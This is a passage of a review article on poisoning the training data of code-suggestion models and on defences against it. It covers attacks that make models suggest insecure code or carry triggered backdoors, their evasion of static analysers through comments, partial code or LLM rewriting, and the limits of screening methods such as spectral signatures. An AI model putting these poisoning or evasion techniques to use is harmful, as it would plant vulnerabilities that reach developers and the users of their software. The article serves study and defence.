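# Defending code-suggestion models against poisoned training data: resilient training and testing of suggested code

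## How poisoned training code leads a model to suggest insecure code

A code-suggestion model is a language model that continues or writes code based on the surrounding code and comments. GitHub introduced Copilot, an early and widely known product of this kind, in June 2021, and programmers now use such models to write anything from the rest of a line to a whole program. The models are trained on very large collections of public code, which almost anyone can add to by publishing files. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants samples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Much of the research concerns attacks that make the model suggest insecure code during ordinary work, when the programmer has no particular reason to distrust it.

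Defenders can screen the training files for poisoned code, train the model in a way that keeps it from learning the poison, repair a model they suspect is poisoned, test a model before release, or check each suggestion before it enters a program. How well each defense works depends on how the poison gets into the training data and what it looks like.

### From public code to a trained model

Companies usually train a code-suggestion model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text and code from the tokens before it. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as code in a single programming language. For example, the software company Salesforce first trained CodeGen, a family of open models, on a mixed text collection that included some GitHub code. It then continued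 training on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python files from GitHub alone.

The training objective at each of these stages is prediction, which does not distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If the training files for a task repeatedly use an insecure call, the model assigns that call a higher probability when it is given the same task.

The simplest way for an attacker to poison a model's training data is to publish code in a public repository, which requires only a GitHub account. Companies often choose training repositories by popularity, which on GitHub is measured in stars. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) found that 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python. One person can give a repository stars from many fake accounts, and some websites claim to sell them. The paper distinguishes data poisoning from model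 poisoning, in which an attacker with access to the model's supply chain changes its parameters directly, for instance by controlling the server that trains it.

Pre-training also draws on the wider web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attacker's public comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulated injections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%. The planted text was prose, so this figure is only a rough guide for code snippets.

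*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) sets out a threat model typical of this research. The attacker can add or alter some of the files that a company downloads for fine-tuning, but does not know the model's architecture, has no other access to the training, and cannot change what the programmer later types. That last condition separates poisoning from context injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the model processes while in use. Poisoning instead acts through the model's learned parameters (*Hidden in the Comments*, 2026). The threat model also assumes that programmers vet suggestions only lightly.

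### A web page with one unsafe call

Aghakhani and colleagues illustrate the attack with a developer using Flask, a Python framework for building websites. The developer is writing the function that serves a user's profile page. The function reads a user name from the request, opens the page's template file, and must then combine the two. A clean model suggests `render_template()`, Flask's function for this. By default it escapes the user name, meaning it neutralises any HTML in the name before the page reaches a browser. A poisoned model suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`, which calls the underlying template engine directly and leaves escaping off by default. This call is the target code, the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest.

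Both calls produce the same page for an ordinary name, so the flaw is easy to miss in a quick test. But if someone supplies a script instead of a name, the unsafe version passes it through unchanged and the visitor's browser runs it. The script can then steal the visitor's cookies, for example. This weakness is called cross-site scripting. It is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of software weakness types, and ranked second on the 2022 list of the most serious weaknesses.

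The unsafe call is rare in natural code. Aghakhani and colleagues found it seven times in 18,310 public repositories, and their model never suggested it before poisoning. The attacker therefore has to teach the model something nearly new, which is hard. The rarity also makes the results easy to interpret, since almost every appearance of the call must come from the poison.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

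In triggerless poisoning, the coding task alone can lead the model to suggest unsafe code, so any developer rendering a Flask template may get the unsafe call. A backdoored model suggests it only when the prompt also contains a trigger, such as a particular comment, import line or copyright notice.

Schuster and colleagues tested poisoning with and without a trigger, trying to make a model suggest ECB, an old encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data it encrypts. Their model, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, never ranked ECB as its top suggestion before the attack and always did after triggerless poisoning. They then used text that identifies a particular repository as the trigger. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of test files from the targeted repositories, but also in 22.0% of files from other repositories, which the attack was not meant to affect.

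In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) closely linked the unsafe call in the Flask example to a fixed comment that served as the trigger. After one pass through the poisoned data, the model wrote the unsafe call in 154 of 400 suggestions when the comment was present and in 3 of 400 when it was absent. With an unrelated import line as the trigger, the counts were 149 and 78. They suggest that a trigger made of code is harder for the model to distinguish from normal programming patterns because it resembles them.

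A tester who asks a model for enough Flask pages will probably encounter triggerless poisoning, but might never find a well-made backdoor without guessing its trigger.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 80,000 files, and an attacker wrote 160 of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned, is 0.2%. The company's detector flags 1,000 of the files, and 120 of those are poisoned.

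- Precision is the share of flagged files that are truly poisoned: 120 of 1,000, or 12%.
- Recall is the share of poisoned files that the detector flags: 120 of 160, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean files that the detector wrongly flags: 880 of 79,840, or 1.1%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.12 × 0.75 / (0.12 + 0.75), or about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

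With a false positive rate of 1.1%, about seven of every eight flagged files are clean. Clean files outnumber poisoned ones 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many more false alarms than correct detections.

The attack success rate is the share of relevant prompts on which the poisoned model produces the target code. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers often report attack@k, the share of relevant prompts for which at least one of k sampled suggestions contains the target code. If the company samples ten suggestions for each of 40 Flask prompts, and the unsafe call appears at least once for 16 of those prompts, attack@10 is 40%.

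Attack@10 can overstate the risk to a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time. In the test with the comment trigger, Yan and colleagues got at least one unsafe suggestion for 22 of 40 prompts, or 55%, but only 38.5% of all suggestions were unsafe. They and Aghakhani's group sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the highest result, so their figures lean towards the worst case.

### Four kinds of poison

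The attacks on code-suggestion models differ mainly in what they get past.

Schuster and colleagues put the insecure code into the training files without disguising it. Aghakhani and colleagues extended this approach to longer pieces of target code and named it Simple. In the Flask case, Semgrep, a static analyser (a program that looks for faults in code without running it), found every poisoned file with one existing rule.

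The Covert attack moves the insecure code into comments and docstrings, the blocks of text that document Python code. Static analysers generally skip these, but language models train on them like any other text, and the pattern carries over into the working code they suggest. A plain text search of the whole file would still find the unsafe call if the defender knows what to search for.

TrojanPuzzle removes that option too, because its poisoned files never contain the full target code. A key word is always missing, and the model learns to take it from the developer's prompt. In the Flask example, that word already appears in an import statement in 98% of the relevant files, so the attacker does not have to arrange for it to be there.

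All three attacks lead the model to suggest recognisably insecure code, which a scanner can catch. CodeBreaker, an attack by Yan and colleagues, disguises the insecure code itself. They had GPT-4 rewrite the code so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the patterns that analysers look for, so analysers can miss it in both the training files and the model's suggestions. Across 15 weaknesses, the rewritten code always got past the static analyser Semgrep, but another analyser, CodeQL, still caught 38% of the versions for one weakness and 18% for another.

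Yan and colleagues also object that Covert and TrojanPuzzle fail against any company that strips comments before fine-tuning. This is true, but stripping them probably makes the model's suggestions worse, as Aghakhani's group cites earlier work on how useful comments are for code suggestion. Researchers have since published more attacks. *Poison with Style* (2026), for instance, describes one that covers five CWE weakness types.

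The table shows results for a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The attack@10 column averages results across four weaknesses and three lengths of fine-tuning. The last column covers only the Flask example, with a comment as the trigger, after one pass through the data.

| Attack | What it gets past | attack@10 (Aghakhani and colleagues) | Flask prompts with an unsafe suggestion, of 40 (Yan and colleagues) |
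|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nothing, if the defender scans the training files | 41.88% | 22 |
| Covert | Scanners that skip comments | 41.25% | 9 |
| TrojanPuzzle | Also text searches for the full target code | 20.42% | 8 |
| CodeBreaker | Most scans of training files and of suggestions | not tested | 25 |

Hiding the poison in comments, as Covert does, barely lowered the attack's average success rate, while leaving out part of the target code, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved it. With 50 suggestions per prompt instead of ten, the rates for Simple, Covert and TrojanPuzzle rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%.

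These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since 350 million parameters is tiny by current standards. A CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly more resistant, at 35.42%, 34.58% and 18.54%. Results varied a lot around these averages. The attacks did worst on cross-site scripting and much better on path traversal (CWE-22), a flaw that lets outsiders read files they should not see. But poisoning does not explain all of the path-traversal results, because the base model produced the target code at least once in ten tries for 12.5% of the prompts even without it.

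Ordinary quality checks showed little sign of the poisoning. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as cleanly trained ones on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen code. Results on a standard set of programming problems were mixed, and the poisoned models performed about as well as the base model.

### Why more clean data does not dilute the poison

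A company can dilute poisoned code by adding clean files, but the attacks can still succeed. Adding clean files always lowers the poisoning rate, which is p / (p + c), where p is the number of poisoned files and c the number of clean ones. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files, which halved the rate to 0.1%. Average attack@10 fell slightly, to 36.25% for Simple and 34.79% for Covert, and barely changed for TrojanPuzzle, at 20.0%.

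Enlarging the path-traversal trial to 240,000 files, which lowered the poisoning rate from 0.2% to 0.067%, did not significantly change the results. The best attack@10 rates were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% at the original rate.

The researchers attribute this to large language models' ability to memorise rare training examples, which means the poison only has to be present. Another reason is probably that random clean code rarely involves the poisoned task. The researchers found that only 88 of the more than 200,000 files in one portion of their dataset used the safe version of the path-traversal call, so most of the extra files gave the model no evidence against the attacker's version.

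In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They pre-trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the attack's success.

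At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try posting comments on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. This would be a lot of work by hand, but software that posts comments automatically could do it easily.

The figure of 250 poisoned examples cannot be assumed to apply to insecure code. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, language switching and compliance with harmful requests, which may be easier to teach than inserting a plausible vulnerability in the right place. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make a hidden, malicious tool call. They also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but the attack never worked with fewer than 750.

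Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive the training that companies do after pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. With a rarer trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced success from 20.0% to 1.4%. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because the corpus stayed the same size and the cut therefore reduced both the number of poisoned documents and their share. It suggests that harder behaviours need many more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker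 can plant subtle code vulnerabilities this durably.

Clean data can even help an attacker plant a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model fine-tuned on them kept answering in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

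The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the behaviour goes with the name or with the task, while clean examples of the same task without the name indicate that it goes with the name. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the experiments did not involve code, but the result is a reason not to rely on extra clean data as a defence.

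### Cases outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a confirmed case in which someone poisoned public code and a commercial code-suggestion model then offered programmers the intended vulnerability. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest incident, from November 2024. A user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent web address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Security experts later found that the scammers had spread documentation for the fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use.

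To check how common this is, Chen and colleagues generated programming requests from the contents of known scam pages and gave them to four commercial models. Of the resulting programs, 4.24% contained a malicious address. They then tested seven models from 2025 on 1,377 requests that had led all four of the original models to produce malicious addresses, and the seven models did the same for 12.9% to 47.3% of them. These are stress-test results, not estimates of what a typical programmer would see. Some of the requests named a scam site, but GPT-5 still produced malicious addresses for 213 of the 1,035 that did not.

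This is good evidence that harmful material planted on the public web ends up in generated code, but weaker evidence of deliberate data poisoning. Chen and colleagues infer from the models' behaviour that the addresses came from training data, without tracing them to particular files, and the scammers may have been targeting only human readers.

### Two remedies

Aghakhani and colleagues called for resilient training methods or rigorous testing of suggestions before they reach programmers. They had found that static analysers cannot remove poison that contains no working insecure code, and that fine-pruning, the one repair method they evaluated, only partly undid the attacks. They were also wary of relying on security scans of the programmer's finished code, because the code an attacker wants suggested need not be insecure. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its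 own libraries over a competitor's, and a vulnerability scanner would not flag them.

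## Finding and removing poisoned files before training

A company can screen its training files and discard the poisoned ones before training its model. Methods that only read the files take the least compute. Others train a model on the suspect data, then look for files that the model processes in an unusual way. Most tests of these methods used poisoning rates between 1% and 20%, well above the 0.2% that is enough to make a model suggest insecure code.

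### Static analysers, text searches and near-duplicates

A static analyser such as Semgrep compares code with rules that each describe a known unsafe pattern. Semgrep matches these rules directly against the source text and does not need a complete program, so it suits training sets made up of separate snippets.

Static analysis works well when the insecure code is undisguised. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) made 2,800 poisoned Python files for each of seven weaknesses and scanned them with Semgrep, using its own rules and some they wrote. With undisguised code, Semgrep flagged at least 2,320 files for each of six weaknesses. It flagged only 1,120 for path traversal, because the rule for that weakness also checks whether outside input reaches the unsafe call.

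They then disguised the files so that the full insecure call never appeared, as in TrojanPuzzle. Semgrep now flagged no files for five weaknesses and 80 files for each of the other two. Those 80 were copies of one original file that already broke a rule for an unrelated reason.

Static analysis reliably detects only the Simple attack. A text search for the unsafe call also detects Covert, but both methods miss TrojanPuzzle and most of CodeBreaker's rewritten code.

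Schuster and colleagues considered detecting poisoned files by the side effects of the attack rather than by the insecure code itself. For example, their own poisoned files included several slightly altered copies of the same originals. A filter could find these copies, but an attacker could evade it by varying them more.

They also considered repository size. Putting all their poisoned files in one repository would have made it larger than about 98% of the others. But repositories that large supplied about 42% of the code in the training set, so a company could not simply drop them.

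Removing near-duplicates is another easy step, and it targets the common shortcut of making many poisoned files from a few originals. Rubel and colleagues made their 2,800 files from only 40 originals, so thorough deduplication would leave very few. To test whether the attack needs the copies, they poisoned a model with 350 million parameters using distinct files, at a poisoning rate of 2%. The attack became much less effective for two weaknesses, but four other versions still produced the target code in 46% to 64% of suggestions. Rubel and colleagues doubt that the lack of copies caused the drop, because the new files combined functions in unnatural ways. Deduplication makes poisoning harder because the attacker needs more distinct files, but it does not prevent it.

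Similarity tools are no better at protecting a single project from poisoned files aimed at it. Schuster and colleagues used MOSS, a program that detects copied code, to compare targeted projects with the files meant to poison suggestions for them. It matched 42 lines on average, slightly fewer than the 46 it matched in randomly chosen files.

### Tokens that make code less natural

Some poisoned files have no recognisable security flaw but contain an odd-looking trigger, such as a meaningless suffix on a variable name or a line of code that can never run. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes KillBadCode, a method for finding these files. It relies on an older finding that human-written code is repetitive enough for a very simple statistical model to predict well. An inserted trigger tends to break the usual patterns.

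The statistical model is a 4-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the three tokens before it. Its average surprise at a snippet of n tokens is the cross-entropy:

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁)

The lower the value, the more natural the code looks to the model. KillBadCode uses it as follows:

1. Train the 4-gram model on about 2,000 snippets of clean code in the same programming language.
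2. Calculate H for each snippet in the suspect dataset, then delete one token at a time and calculate it again. If H falls, record the size of the fall as a score for the deleted token.
3. Add up each token's scores over the whole dataset and treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers.
4. Remove every sample that contains one of those tokens.

Adding up each token's scores across the dataset is the main improvement over ONION, an earlier method for ordinary text that checks each sample separately. The total helps because many harmless tokens are surprising in a particular place. In one snippet, the ordinary token "hex" scored higher than the trigger "rb", but the trigger's total over the whole dataset was far higher. When Sun and colleagues adapted ONION to code, it wrongly flagged an average of 63% to 80% of clean samples, depending on the dataset.

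KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in 20 tests covering five kinds of trigger and four datasets, with 1% of the samples poisoned. The reported false positive rate averaged 8.30% and ranged from 0.5% to 23.4% across tests. Screening took between 5 and 43 minutes. For a model that repairs faulty code, removing the flagged samples before training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.8%.

Using a more capable language model made the method worse. In one comparison, the 4-gram model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean samples, while Code Llama, a large model for code, flagged 92.9% and took 21 hours instead of 20 minutes. This is probably because a large model can use the rest of the file to predict an inserted token, so it doesn't assign the token an unusually low probability.

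The method is also sensitive to the choice of tokeniser, the component that splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues switched to a different one, average recall on one dataset fell from 100% to 8.4%. The new tokeniser cut code into larger pieces, which obscured the triggers.

An attacker who knows about KillBadCode can choose more natural triggers, but the defense still found about 95% of the poisoned samples in two tests of such triggers. A very common word such as "get" would look natural but make a poor trigger, because it already appears in too many harmless contexts in the training data. In one large Python dataset, it appears in 61% of the snippets.

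The bigger problem for code suggestion is that the method does not cover some of the relevant attacks. Sun and colleagues note that it is unsuitable for triggers in comments, which some attacks on code-suggestion models use. Triggerless poison also has no trigger token for it to find. The four datasets covered finding defects, finding copied code, searching for code and repairing it, so none involved suggesting insecure code.

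### Detectors trained to recognise poison

CodeDetector, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses a model trained on the suspect data to look for triggers. It first finds influential tokens with integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. It then checks how much each one harms the model's performance on test data. If the harm exceeds a threshold, the method treats the token as a trigger and removes the samples that contain it.

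CodeDetector works for a trigger made of one token but not for one made of several. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a full line of dead code reduced the model's F1 score to almost zero, but the most harmful single token in that line lowered it by only 0.01, far below CodeDetector's threshold of 0.3. However, the researchers had to rebuild CodeDetector from its published description, so they left its full results out of their main comparison.

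CodeGarrison, introduced in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025), learns from labelled examples instead. It converts each snippet into numbers with three existing models, one for the code's syntax, one for its meaning, and one for its wording. A neural network then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the snippet is poisoned.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on 250,000 Java samples, half of them poisoned with one of four techniques, and it classified about 93.5% correctly. To imitate a new attack, they left each technique out of training in turn and tested the retrained detector on it. Accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 95.1% for three of the techniques but fell to 60.9% for the other, where guessing would get 50%. Samples made with that technique produced almost the same numbers as clean code, so the network had little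 basis for telling them apart.

The high scores may not carry over to code suggestion. All four techniques rename variables or add dead code to mislead a model that analyses programs. None of them plants insecure code, so Ghannoum and Ghafari did not test whether the detector could recognise it. The claimed advantage over ONION is also unclear, because the paper gives ONION's accuracy on the same attack as 91.1% in one place and 48.7% in another.

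*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) applies trained detectors to hardware code, which describes the circuits of a chip. The attacker wants the model to add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, when the prompt contains a trigger. SafeTune screens both the code and the written request in each training example. A neural network examines how data flows through the circuit and rejects designs that resemble known Trojans. Another model scores the request for suspicious wording, and the system replaces the request with the least suspicious of several paraphrases.

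Filtering the training data barely helped. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 94% for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and 96% for another, CodeLlama-13B. After filtering, the rates were 91% and 94%. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that rewrites the user's prompt when the model is in use, which removes many of the triggers:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
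|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtering the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewriting the user's prompts | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

The test used 125 prompts, so the four points that filtering added to prompt rewriting for Qwen come to about five prompts. Filtering barely changed either model's score on a benchmark of ordinary circuit design. But Rezakhani and colleagues do not report what share of the poisoned samples the filter caught, so it is hard to tell whether it missed most of them or whether the few that remained were enough to poison the models.

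### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures is a method from image recognition for finding poisoned files using a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes from each file. If the poisoned files share a feature that the model has learnt, their representations should differ from those of clean files in a consistent direction.

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset. Run each file xᵢ through it and record the representation R(xᵢ).
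2. Centre the representations by subtracting their mean, R̄, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the rows vary most. These are the top right singular vectors of M, written v₁, v₂ and so on.
4. Score each file by its squared projection onto the top k of these vectors: τᵢ = Σⱼ ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · vⱼ)², where j runs from 1 to k.
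5. Remove the files with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest. Defenders usually remove 1.5 times as many files as they expect to be poisoned.

The original method used only the top vector (k = 1), but studies of code commonly use ten.

Suppose a share ε of the files is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by a vector Δ. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If this is large compared with the natural variation among files, the top vector will point towards the poisoned files and the method should work. The factor ε(1 − ε) is 0.16 at a poisoning rate of 20% but only about 0.002 at 0.2%, so the same difference between the groups gives a signal about 80 times weaker, which ordinary differences between programs can hide.

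In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the defence's usual settings suit code. The model's task was to describe what a piece of Python code does, and the backdoor made it describe any code containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. They tried 28 settings of the defence against each attack, varying the number of vectors, the share of files removed and the model that produced the representations.

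The usual settings stopped all three attacks at 1% poisoning but did badly at higher rates. At 5%, one attack still succeeded every time, though better settings cut its success rate to 4.3%. At 10%, the same attack succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings.

The number of vectors mattered most at the lowest poisoning rate. With 1% of the data poisoned, settings with ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. This fits the calculation above, because a weak signal will not be among the first few directions. Le and colleagues recommend fewer vectors at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the averages were 75.9% with few vectors and 82.2% with many, and the margins of error overlap.

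The researchers found the best settings by trying all of them against attacks they had created. A defender cannot do this because they do not know the trigger or the poisoning rate. Better settings also did not always help on a newer model. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 1% poisoning, going from 10 vectors to 50 halved the success rates of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but the third attack still succeeded every time.

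Le and colleagues also found that recall is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives. The share of remaining files that are clean predicted this better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's actual success, compared with 0.31 for recall. But the attack can still work when this share is high. In one case, 99.83% of the remaining files were clean, and the backdoor succeeded about 28% of the time.

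Results for insecure code suggestions are mixed. For most of the disguised attacks that Rubel and colleagues tested, discarding about 3% of the training data removed 80% of the poison. This is one of the best results for any screening method on this problem. Their poison contained many near-copies, which probably helped because similar files have similar representations.

They had much less success with an attack in which a comment in the prompt determines which words the model copies into its suggestion. To catch 80% of that poison, they had to discard more than 60% of the training data, which is hardly better than removing files at random. However, the attack was weak, producing the intended code in at most 23.4% of suggestions at a poisoning rate of 2%.

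Schuster and colleagues got far worse results with undisguised poison, even though they let the defender use some of the attacker's files to set the threshold. In eight tests, spectral signatures caught 39% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 17.8% to 89.8% of the clean ones.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses the same kind of information but divides the files into groups instead of ranking them. The defender runs the training files through the suspect model and records the activations (the outputs of the model's artificial neurons) in its last hidden layer. Each file yields a list of hundreds of numbers, which the defender compresses into a few dimensions, for instance by principal component analysis. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then splits the files into two groups, and the defender treats one of them, usually the smaller, as poisoned.

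Activation clustering is based on the idea that a model reaches its output differently when it relies on a trigger. But k-means, when set to produce two groups, will split any dataset in two, even a clean one. On clean data, one version of the method flagged 61% of the samples, while a version with a different clustering algorithm flagged only 1%. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, activation clustering caught between 73% and 100% of the poison, usually more than spectral signatures did, but it also flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of the clean files.

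Both methods do worse when the trigger is a coding style. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used rare but valid ways of writing ordinary code as triggers, such as an unusual form of loop. It tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer detectors at a poisoning rate of 10%. On the model CodeT5, the four detectors caught an average of 18.4% of the samples with style triggers, compared with averages between 52% and 66% for samples with inserted or renamed code. The rate for style triggers was similarly low, 21.1%, on the larger model StarCoder.

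### Poison that has no trigger

Most of the tests so far involved a trigger, which a detector can look for. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested three screening methods on poison without triggers. Each training sample pairs a written task description with Python code that performs the task. A poisoned sample keeps the description but replaces the secure code with insecure code that does the same job. Improta checked the samples by hand and removed comments and wording that would have revealed which ones were insecure.

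The training set had 1,200 samples, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were poisoned. Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on each version. Spectral signatures and activation clustering used these models' representations, while Semgrep scanned the code directly.

The table gives F1 scores for spectral signatures on each model and the full results for Semgrep. The last column, added here for comparison, is the F1 score a defender would get by flagging every sample.

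| Poisoned | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Spectral, AST-T5 | Semgrep precision | Semgrep recall | Semgrep F1 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

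The best score for spectral signatures, 0.34, is almost the same as the score for flagging everything. In that test, half of the samples the method flagged were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from random choice, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned samples. On CodeBERT it did worse than chance, with a precision of 0.03 at the same poisoning rate.

At its best, activation clustering did slightly better, with F1 scores of 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, both at 20% poisoning. No version of it worked well on all the models. The false alarm rates of 61% and 1% on clean data, mentioned above, both come from this study's tests on CodeT5+.

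Semgrep did best, with an F1 score of up to 0.70, probably because this poison contained working insecure code in plain view, which is what Semgrep looks for. It would do far worse against the disguised attacks. Semgrep missed about 40% of the poisoned samples at every rate, and on the clean set it wrongly flagged 91 of the 1,200 samples, or 7.6%. Improta considers it a useful first check but not a reliable defence.

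The study's dataset is tiny compared with those that companies use, and CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have only about 220 million parameters each. Representations from larger models might separate secure and insecure code better, but none of these studies tests that on triggerless poison.

### Why most flagged files would be clean

Semgrep's precision rose from 0.30 to 0.80 as Improta added more poison, while its recall hardly changed. Semgrep was not getting much better at recognising poisoned code. There was simply more of it to find. If p is the poisoning rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

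precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In the earlier example, a company has 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. With a recall of 0.6, Semgrep would flag 96 of the poisoned files. At the 7.6% false positive rate from Improta's clean set, it would also flag about 6,055 of the 79,840 clean files. Only about one in 64 of the 6,151 flagged files would be poisoned, a precision of about 1.6%. A company that relied on the precision figure of 0.80 would expect four in five to be poisoned.

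The other detectors have the same problem. The table applies their published error rates to the same 80,000 files. The rates come from different attacks and datasets, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Detector and source of its error rates | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned files flagged | Clean files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (Improta) | 60% | 7.6% | 96 | 6,055 | 1.6% |
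| KillBadCode (Sun and colleagues) | 100% | 8.3% | 160 | 6,627 | 2.4% |
| CodeGarrison (Ghannoum and Ghafari) | 92% | 3.8% | 147 | 2,998 | 4.7% |
| Spectral signatures, best case (Schuster and colleagues) | 100% | 17.8% | 160 | 14,212 | 1.1% |

Sun and colleagues report a precision of 78% to 100% for KillBadCode, much higher than the precision of about 11% that their own error rates give at 1% poisoning. The reported figures would fit a dataset with roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples. CodeGarrison's reported precision of about 94% comes from such a dataset.

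Spectral signatures look better in the work of Rubel and colleagues, where a typical result implies a false positive rate of about 0.6%. At that rate and a recall of 80%, about one in five flagged files would be poisoned. But they tested the method with more than 2% of the data poisoned, and its signal weakens as that share falls.

Half of the flagged files would be poisoned only if Semgrep's false positive rate were 0.12%, about 60 times lower than Improta measured. Checking all 6,151 flagged files by hand would take about 200 hours at two minutes each, and the reviewer would need to recognise insecure code that looks ordinary.

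The company could instead delete every flagged file without checking. This would remove 7.6% of the clean data, and the lost files may be some of the most useful for security. In Improta's experiment, the number of clean samples that Semgrep flagged fell from 91 to 38 as poisoned samples replaced 240 of the secure ones. This suggests that Semgrep had flagged about 22% of those secure samples, compared with 4% of the other clean ones. Secure code for a sensitive task often resembles the insecure version, so deleting everything flagged could remove many of the examples that teach a model the safe way to do it. The 64 poisoned files that Semgrep missed would still be in the training set.

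## Training methods that limit what a model learns from poisoned files

Screening misses some poisoned files, so a company may also want a training method that keeps the model from learning them. One approach is to reduce the influence of surprising samples, on the theory that poisoned samples are surprising. Another is to plant a harmless backdoor that displaces the attacker's. A third is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among them, which can give a mathematical guarantee. Nearly all tests of these methods so far have used poison with a trigger.

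### Why a surprising token has a large effect

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, or prediction error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the measure of surprise that KillBadCode also uses. For a single token it is

L = −log p

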